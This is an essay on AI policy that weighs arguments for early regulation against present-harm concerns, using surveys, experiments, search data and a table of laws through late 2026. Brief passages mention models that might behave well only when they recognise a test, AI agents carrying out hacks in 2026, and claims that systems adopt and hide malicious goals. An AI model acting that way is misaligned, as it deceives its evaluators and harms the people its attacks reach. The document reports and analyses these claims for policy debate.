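Both accounts describe future systems. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* gives a more ordinary example of an irreversible step. A developer can fix a closed model after someone discovers a way to misuse it, but nobody can fix every downloaded copy of an open model. So if regulators want to check an open model for dangerous abilities, they have to do it before its release. At the time of writing, though, Bengio thought that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm, and that elected governments should decide when that had changed.

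Irreversibility is also a reason for caution about regulation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licences would concentrate power in a few companies, that power might be hard to take away. Bengio shares this concern and suggests that governments could require AI companies to put independent scientists and representatives of civil society on their boards. The argument for acting early is therefore most convincing when a precaution can later be withdrawn, such as a 90-day waiting period, and the harm it guards against can't be undone, such as the release of a pathogen.

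### Laws, treaties and research take years

Bengio argues that nobody knows when AI will match human experts at almost every mental task, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to establish. A government that waits to start until such a system is close will probably finish too late. The argument requires only that the system might be close. Bengio adds that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, expected its abilities to be decades away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

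Safety research can also be slow. Bengio and colleagues say that training bigger models often makes them more capable, but that this alone can't solve the main safety problems. Some of these problems may need breakthroughs, and the paper cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

A treaty needs a shared interest and a way to verify compliance. Bengio thinks verification is especially difficult for AI, because software is easy to change and hide. One possible solution is to build advanced chips that run only code approved by an authority both sides have chosen. Few companies can make such chips, so governments might be able to require this. He accepts that the method could fail if powerful models could be trained with far less computation. Since training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, governments that want to use this method have reason to develop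 it soon and not to rely on it alone.

The AI Futures Project argues for early action by noting that people now wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less, and prescribed fewer antibiotics. These examples are weaker than they look because they include only problems that did arise, and people don't regret failing to prepare for crises that never came. The Project grants that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, which reduces the value of acting early, though not to zero.

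The lead-time argument also creates a difficulty for Amodei, who feared in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass will come too late. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his answer that companies should set voluntary standards while legislators work. But companies have a commercial reason to weaken those standards. Zvi reports that the companies that promised to admit evaluators have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

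### Evidence may come too late

Bengio and colleagues doubt that clear evidence of danger will arrive before the harm does, because current tests for dangerous abilities are only spot checks. Testers who see a model break into a computer know that it can, but if it fails, they can't rule out the ability, because a slightly different setting or some further training might reveal it. A more advanced system might also behave well only when it recognizes a test, so good results would be least reliable for the systems that regulators most need to understand.

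For this reason Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof. Experts may also have to warn of a danger before they can prove it, as in Price's Challenger example. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had foreseen the problem with the seals six months before the launch and warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". When they argued for a delay the day before the launch, a NASA manager asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. The engineers were right, although they had no large set of trials to prove their case.

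Price acknowledges that Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they were worried about, while AI scientists are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built. The engineers could also say that warmer weather would make the launch safer.

People who say the evidence will come too late should be able to say what would reassure them, because otherwise no test result could count against their fears. A safety case partly solves this problem because its claims are testable. It also doesn't require agreement about how powerful AI will become. As Bengio and colleagues note, a system with limited abilities is easier to show to be safe, so the burden on developers would be light if progress stalled.

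### A small chance of a very large loss

Price argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should fall as the possible loss grows. This rule is hard to reject, but it only covers which risks deserve attention. A government also has to decide how much to spend on them and when.

An illustrative example with made-up numbers helps with both. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do and C the cost of preparing now. Preparing now is better than waiting if:

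C < p × H × (share of harm prevented by acting now − share prevented by acting late)

Suppose the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, early preparation would prevent 30% of it and late action would prevent 10%.

| | If p is 1% | If p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with no action | $100B | $1B |
| Expected harm prevented by acting now | $30B | $300M |
| Expected harm prevented by acting late | $10B | $100M |
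| Most that early preparation is worth | $20B | $200M |

A $100 million research programme is worth its cost in either case, but a $5 billion programme is worth it only if p is above 0.25%. Two people who agree about everything except p can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the larger one, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can know p.

The value of early preparation also depends on how well late action would work. Early preparation is worth up to $30 billion at a 1% risk if late action would prevent nothing, but it adds no value if late action would work just as well, however likely the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks governments can respond quickly therefore has a reason to wait even if they accept a high estimate of the danger.

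Waiting might also save the cost of preparation by showing that the danger isn't real. The formula already includes this possible saving because it sets the cost of late action at zero. If late action instead cost C, spent only if the danger proved real, the most worth spending on early preparation at a 1% risk would rise from $20 billion to about $20.2 billion.

Price admits that the probabilities are rough and contested, but says the same is true of risk management generally. A government that turns down the $100 million programme is still making a choice, and is acting as if the risk were very low or early preparation made little difference.

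### When tiny probabilities could justify anything

Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager also applies to this reasoning, since any danger can seem urgent if the described loss is large enough. Like Price, Bengio replies that the probabilities aren't tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. He trusts such surveys about as much as economists' combined long-term forecasts, and doesn't think they are enough to drive policy by themselves.

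His better reply is that the argument doesn't need an infinite loss. In the example, if p were one in a billion, early preparation would be worth only $2,000. To justify spending $20 billion at that probability, someone would have to value the loss at $100 million trillion. Some supporters of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, reach such values by counting all the people who could live in the distant future. The objection is serious for them because their conclusions can depend on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. A government can fund preparation without sharing their view, since the case for the $100 million programme counted only $10 trillion of harm, less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year.

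### Acting early on the wrong thing

Early action can also waste time and money. Amodei himself says the idea of pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to study how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" for safety research, so extra time would now be useful.

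If he is right, the people who signed the March 2023 letter asked for the wrong thing, even if they were right about the danger, because a pause then would have delayed the models that researchers needed to study. But other early work would have stayed useful. Auditors who gained experience on the models of 2023, for example, would have been better prepared for those of 2026.

Bengio and colleagues propose reducing the risk of mistimed rules with laws that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities. Requirements would tighten if progress is fast and relax if it slows, so legislators could agree on a law without agreeing on a forecast. But someone has to notice when a model reaches those abilities, and Bengio and colleagues say that current tests can miss dangerous ones. They therefore want large safety margins, which would make the rules apply to some harmless models.

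Some of those who signed the employees' letter also expect mistakes. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberately controlling the pace of AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hopes they won't become excessive. Their doubts are good reasons to develop the tools before anyone has to use them, and to test them on a small scale first.

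### What a delay would cost

Slowing AI down could hurt the people it would otherwise have helped. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bengio accepts that caution might mean finding a cure for cancer "a bit later", but thinks a faster cure isn't worth the risk that everyone dies.

Whether that is right depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If slowing AI delayed a cure by a year, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.125 percentage points to save as many of the eight billion people now alive. If it removed a fifth of the risk, it would save more lives than were lost to the delay only if the original risk was above about 0.6%. The superforecasters' median estimate from the 2022 tournament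 (0.38%) is below that threshold, and the AI experts' (3%) is above it.

This calculation is crude. It ignores future generations, which would favour caution, and the other diseases AI might cure, which would favour speed. Delaying AI by a year also wouldn't necessarily delay a cure by a year, because clinical trials would still take time. But the calculation explains why someone could support preparation and still oppose a slowdown, since safety research need not delay a cure.

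Amodei's specific measures are more modest than a year's slowdown. According to Common Dreams, he said on X that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also be a fairly small burden if companies had to observe it only once, but the delays could add up if AI systems began producing new generations of models every few months.

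A slowdown that covers only some countries may also help their rivals catch up. Amodei wants China's cooperation but also wants to keep advanced chips from it, and withholding the chips makes cooperation harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. President Trump also rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a more modest step that Amodei welcomes in his second essay. The hotline requires far less trust than a limit on the pace of AI development, and it would be useful in ordinary accidents as well as extreme ones.

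### What sceptics concede

Josh Marshall, who considers predictions of extinction a distraction, has moved some way towards this view on practical grounds. In Talking Points Memo, he discusses David Robinson, who joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the industry's promises and its fears, led the team that wrote its safety documentation, and later resigned. Robinson now thinks he can't rule out catastrophe, and wants the government to regulate advanced AI as cautiously as it does nuclear power and aviation. Marshall suspects that Robinson may have absorbed the company's assumptions during his three years there, but he finds the proposal "eminently reasonable" because developers don't really know what they are training their models to do. He thinks that would be reckless whether or not superintelligence is possible.

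Narayanan and Kapoor concede a broader point in AI as Normal Technology, agreeing with many of the people they criticize that societies spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Their main evidence is about pandemics. In 2019, before COVID-19, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year.

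That spending would have been good value. If everyone in the world paid that amount for a century, the total would be between $0.8 trillion and $1.6 trillion. If only one such pandemic occurred in that time, and preparation prevented only a tenth of 50 million deaths, the cost would be at most $320,000 per life saved, before counting any economic benefit. American agencies generally value preventing a death at more than $10 million.

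At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations on pandemic preparation since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main reason is that voters reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparation. They consider cybersecurity even worse off, because experts in that field rarely try to model catastrophic failures.

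They accept expected-cost calculations for biological risks but reject their use for existential risk from AI. Pandemics have a historical record that AI takeover lacks.

Governments had solid evidence about pandemics for years and still did very little. This weakens the case for waiting until the danger from AI is well established, though it doesn't make an AI catastrophe any more likely. Better evidence about AI might not lead governments to act either. Narayanan and Kapoor sympathize with people who respond to this inaction by making their warnings more alarming, but they doubt that this leads to better policy.

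## Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

Research so far gives little support to the claim that hearing AI might end humanity may make people care less about biased software, fraud and deepfakes. This is the easiest part of the distraction argument to test. But the results are about the general public, and critics worry at least as much about editors, funders and legislators.

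### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran their experiments in February, May and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, and nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five headlines about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the tone consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

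Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In February they said whether AI could cause each outcome. In May they said how likely it was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they answered all three questions.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause one. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in June, on which the average rose by 0.31, but that increase could easily be chance. If the headlines hadn't changed anyone's mind about catastrophe, their failure to distract people from other harms would mean little. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

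| Question about present harms | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Could AI cause them? (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large an impact? (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
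| How large an impact? (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, three or four results would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one from February is clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 points in May is notable because it came on a question about impact, where critics would expect it. That question is the closest test of the BMJ's suggestion that present harms look trivial beside extinction. The fall was statistically significant before the adjustment and narrowly missed the threshold after it.

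Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check whether their earlier results would hold up, and this one didn't. A rough calculation from the published P-value suggests that the true effect in June was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with May's fall of 0.42. The June averages are probably more reliable, because each person rated every statement about each type of outcome, whereas in May they rated only one, chosen at random. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction effect of this kind is small.

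In June, every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, but participants rated the impact of the two about equally. The scale stopped at ten, which probably kept participants from showing how much worse they consider human extinction than misinformation. If so, the scale might also have hidden some shifts in how people compare present harms with catastrophes.

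### What five headlines cannot test

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction make readers less concerned about present harms. They didn't test the argument Richards and colleagues made in Noema, that such warnings use up limited space and time. In the experiments, a headline about extinction didn't displace any other headline, but in a newspaper it might, because space on the front page is limited. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas legislators with limited time have to choose which ones to address.

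The experiments also measured people's views only soon after reading, so the results can't show what years of such coverage would do. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of warnings, including the extinction statement. If those warnings had made people less concerned about bias, they would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for online studies. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and ideology, but people who answer surveys online may differ from the rest of the public in other ways. These limits don't make the distraction claim more likely to be true, but they do mean that the experiments count much more against one version of it, that frightened readers stop caring about ordinary harms, than against the others.

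### Searches, followers and grants

Evidence on what people did over several months can make up for some of these weaknesses. Warnings of extinction received unusual attention in the spring of 2023, between the open letter in March and the one-sentence statement in May. Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright were all higher after that spring than in the months before it, when ChatGPT was already out, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell.

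These changes prove little on their own, because interest in almost everything to do with AI was growing. A simple causal model is meant to account for that growth. It rests on the assumption that general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and present harms, and that nothing else affects both. Fitted to search data from January 2022 to late 2023, the model gives estimates of how many standard deviations (a measure of normal variation) searches on each topic change in response to a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk.

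| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

The result for copyright fits the distraction claim, and the result for AI ethics fits it weakly. But people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The results for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased software, count against the claim.

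The model's assumption is also doubtful. If an AI company faced a big copyright lawsuit in a week when extinction was out of the news, the resulting interest in copyright would count in the model as evidence that talk of extinction suppresses such interest. The estimated effect was also slightly negative for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose name people would presumably look up more often when extinction was in the news. These estimates are too fragile to settle the question, though they would probably have shown a large and general loss of interest in present harms if there had been one.

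Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender all gained Twitter followers unusually fast during or soon after that spring. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three criticize the extinction warnings and reporters covering the warnings needed critics to quote. They may have gained an audience for that criticism rather than for their work on surveillance or bias.

Grants are more relevant to the complaint about money, and they show that funders did not abandon work on present harms in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work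 of this kind. Foundations are slow to make grants, so they may have decided on some of these before the warnings, and nobody knows what the groups would have received if there had been no warnings.

Later search data also give little sign of distraction, though nobody seems to have rerun the causal model on them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked searches up to August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the extinction statement, the open letter and the summit at Bletchley. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they surged as the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a boy whose death led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. One surge is weak evidence, but it suggests that a present harm can interest people in regulation when three years of warnings about extinction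 haven't.

### What moves people to act

Some of the best evidence on this subject comes from people who take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand safeguards, including Trippenbach and colleagues. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

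In each question, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Over 15 questions, a typical respondent saw each message about three times. Respondents could not call everything important, as they could with the rating scales in the headline experiments.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and it came only fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, who liked it better. Mental health also scored badly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower a whole theme's score, so the exact order is uncertain. The method also measures only relative appeal, so one theme would have to finish last even if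 all 18 messages would have persuaded people to act.

Extinction also came last in a British trial that used a different method. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described its plan for the trial in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It wanted to know why so many people tell pollsters they worry about AI but so few campaign about it. Different participants would read about different harms, and the researchers would then measure what participants intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

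In results published in March 2026, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act among 3,467 British adults, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index compares every theme with the most effective one, so 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes only a few seconds. Social Change Lab itself warns on Manifund that messages which work in a controlled setting may not work in a campaign.

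People don't always act on what worries them most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infer that warfare is the most likely cause of protest. Yet environmental harms ranked first on the index of willingness to act. Jobs ranked first in the American test but only near the middle in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues may have found the reason in focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, not as a political matter.

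Residents who oppose a data centre know what they want and which local officials can grant it. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community, and a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a project in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, drew around 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair, because marching takes more effort than signing. But if any AI issue is now crowding out the others, it could well be data centres' use of electricity and water, and a campaign about water bills doesn't help a job applicant rejected by a hiring program.

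### Why extinction is a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

Avoidance of death can't be the whole explanation, because a teenager's suicide is also a reminder of death, and that story drew enormous interest. A lack of personal connection fits the evidence better, since any parent can imagine losing a child. Personal connection could also explain an apparent exception that Trippenbach and colleagues discuss. The 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinions about nuclear war, but many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

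If this is right, warnings about AI could become more persuasive after a disaster that people can picture. Both message tests took place before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and Coxon's resignation in September, so their rankings may be out of date.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners who fear extinction to talk about jobs and children. They hope concern about everyday harms will give AI more political weight and create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a consultant to Social Change Lab, draws a similar lesson from climate campaigns, because both movements deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate". Climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

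The comparison with climate is only partly convincing. Car engines produce both the fumes that people breathe and the gases that warm the planet, so one policy can reduce both. Chatbots that harm children and AI systems that escape control have less in common. If parents demand age limits for chatbots, a legislature can pass them without regulating frontier models. People who want rules against catastrophe would then have more reason to complain of distraction than those who want rules for present harms.

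### Concern and priority

In October 2025, 80% of Americans told Gallup that they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. But when Gallup asks people to name the most important problem, only about half a percent name AI or advances in computing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these people have something fairly mundane in mind, such as a nearby data centre.

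In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, found a similar gap between how many people worry about AI and how high they rank it as a problem. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Overall, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that someone who ranks AI low may still care about it as part of a problem they rank high. For example, a worker afraid of losing her job to software might well name unemployment.

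If warnings of extinction distracted people from present harms, concern about those harms should have fallen as the warnings accumulated. Polls don't clearly show this. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in several polls, and that concern about job losses and deepfakes has grown in some. Other polls show declining concern about AI's harms or growing optimism about it. Concern about jobs might have grown even faster without the warnings, so the polls can't rule out some distraction, but they make a large effect less likely.

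So few voters name AI as their top concern that there is little attention to divert from one AI harm to another. Even if everyone who named AI switched from worrying about discrimination to worrying about extinction, an ordinary poll couldn't reliably detect the change. Any distraction that matters is therefore more likely to happen among the few people who follow AI closely, including the officials who write the rules.

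AI can matter to politicians even when voters rank it low on average, since a small group that cares intensely may swing a close election. National averages hide such groups. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, which uses a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults from December 2025, describes voters who lean towards the Reform UK party, get more of their news from traditional media and hold stronger views on children's safety and national sovereignty. It warns that campaigners whose contacts are mostly urban and online may not be writing for these voters.

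### The hacks and the resignation

Narayanan and Kapoor think the press gave far too little attention to the attacks by AI agents that came to light in the summer of 2026. By their account, the attacks produced a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and his predictions of extinction drew orders of magnitude more attention. They offer sensible reasons for the difference. Hacks are in the news every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people. A warning that everyone might die is much more vivid, and many AI safety researchers were eager to talk to reporters as soon as an event gave them the chance.

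Coxon's resignation drew international attention. *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (TRT Haber, 2026), from Turkey's state broadcaster, reports that his post on X quickly reached millions of views and that the investor Bill Ackman called it worrying. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), written for Indian readers, adds that he left two months before he would have received his stock options. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senior colleagues who stay rarely give such support to someone who resigns in protest.

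These reports show that the story was popular, but not how much more popular it was than the hacks. A proper test would count articles and readers over the same number of days after each event, and account for other news. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem, so some editors were probably already looking for stories about powerful AI.

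Even if the gap in coverage was as wide as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the resignation can't have caused the neglect of the hacks in July and August, because it came later. The contrast is good evidence that warnings of extinction attract attention, but not that they divert it from harms that have already occurred.

Coxon's resignation may even have drawn new readers' attention to the hacks. He told the Wall Street Journal why he was leaving, and foreign outlets reported on the interview. According to *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, he thought that alarming incidents such as the Hugging Face attack offered some hope of more regulation. The report then explains what the agents had done. *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report by the Greek news site Reporter.gr,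 also describes recent attacks by models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

But the Greek report presents the attacks as proof that AI systems can adopt malicious goals and hide them. This is the kind of story Ball complained about, because it can distract readers from the company's own mistakes. Two articles can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest checking whether warnings of extinction change what people think a present harm is about without making them less interested in it.

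Coxon's millions of views need not contradict the message tests, in which extinction came last, because the tests measured whether a message would make people act, while views show only that people looked. Besides the claim about extinction, readers got the story of a 27-year-old who had given up valuable shares and accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". A named person with something to lose is much easier to relate to than a forecast.

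### From public opinion to legislation

Political scientists compared American policy with public opinion on nearly 1,800 questions over two decades and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that voters have the least influence on subjects they rank low in importance, where lobbyists, officials and experts mostly decide the outcome. AI still ranks low in the polls above.

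This limits what we can conclude about legislation from Hoes and Gilardi. A committee could spend its year on superintelligence while the public remained just as worried about discrimination, because few voters would notice or punish the committee. A message that fails to persuade the public can also still persuade politicians. With a team of three, the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

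ControlAI's success doesn't show that those parliamentarians did less about fraud or deepfakes. To find out, a researcher could track their questions, speeches and bills before and after they signed up, and compare the changes with those among similar colleagues who didn't. It might also be possible to run an experiment in which legislative staff receive a briefing on extinction, a briefing on discrimination or none, and then divide a fixed number of hearing days between several AI bills. Unlike the participants in the headline experiments, the staff would have to take time from one problem to give it to another.

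## What legislatures have actually done

The laws that governments have passed since 2023 give the distraction claim little support. If fear of extinction were pushing ordinary protections aside, bills on near-term harms should stall where laws against catastrophe advance. California has passed both kinds, and Congress has passed very little of either. The European Union fits this pattern less well, because in 2026 it postponed its rules for software that screens job applicants just as it began to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

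The table shows the main measures as they stood in early December 2026. It doesn't show how much effort lawmakers put into addressing each harm, because a short ban and a 269-page bill each get one row.

| Measure | Date | Status | Harms it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Both kinds, from discrimination to weapons |
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | Voluntary agreement on testing | Mainly extreme risks |
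| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2024 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Bias and errors in hiring, credit and similar decisions |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Both kinds, from copyright to large-scale accidents |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Newsom vetoed it | Catastrophes |
| Take It Down Act (US) | May 2025 | In force | Sexual deepfakes |
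| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Mainly catastrophes |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Chatbots that endanger vulnerable users |
| Texas AI law | 2025 | In force since January 2026 | AI that encourages suicide, violence or crime |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Applies from January 2027 | Mainly catastrophes |
| House drafts on frontier AI | From June 2026 | Under revision | Mainly catastrophes, with some on fraud |
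| EU ban on "nudification" | July 2026 | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Mainly AI systems that hack outsiders |

### Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed his executive order on AI five months after the extinction statement, when any shift of attention away from present harms should have been easy to see. According to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, the order directed agencies to look into algorithmic discrimination and synthetic media as well as weapons development. The order also set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Critics called this an arbitrary limit on new models, but developers who crossed it only had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, which ended both the instructions on discrimination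 and the reporting requirement for frontier models.

Members of Congress kept working on present harms in 2023 too. Between June and November they introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and the disclosure of AI-generated content. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and hardly any of these became law, but Congress didn't pass a law on extinction risk instead.

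The agenda at Bletchley fits the distraction claim much better. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk concerned extreme dangers, and only one dealt with democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The British organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit, since a country can ban biased hiring software on its own but needs other countries' help to contain an escaped AI system. It also suits a government that plans to do little about such software at home.

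The delegates' private discussions were more balanced than the agenda. Platformer cites a Bloomberg report that people in the closed sessions mostly agreed about nearer-term harms. Tegmark, who had earlier called for a pause, said people worried about loss of control had realized they must support those who warn about immediate harms, "to get them as allies".

The summit produced a policy paper that 28 countries signed and a non-binding agreement that let governments test leading companies' models before release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had played up existential risk, but he did little to regulate either frontier models or discrimination, so talk of extinction didn't lead him to regulate one instead of the other. His record is closer to Mulgan's complaint that summits and testing agreements substitute for enforceable rules.

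### California changes its mind

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the model down. In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, and said that smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it set strict standards for even a large model's most basic functions.

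Newsom therefore objected to the bill's target. He agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His reasons were closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to those of people who think the danger is imaginary. He may have had other reasons too, since several large technology companies and investors had campaigned against the bill. In the same month he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including ones on election deepfakes, sexual imagery and digital copies of performers.

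A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require a shutdown switch or an outside audit, and a company can comply by describing what it does without the state judging whether its practices are reasonable.

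SB 53 does not seem to have kept California from acting on present harms. Within weeks of signing it, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. He vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers, because he thought its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. He had made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, so he rejected both a bill about catastrophe and a bill about an everyday harm for covering too much. In 2026 California passed laws on firings, AI auditors and other present harms.

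### Other states

New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It will require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

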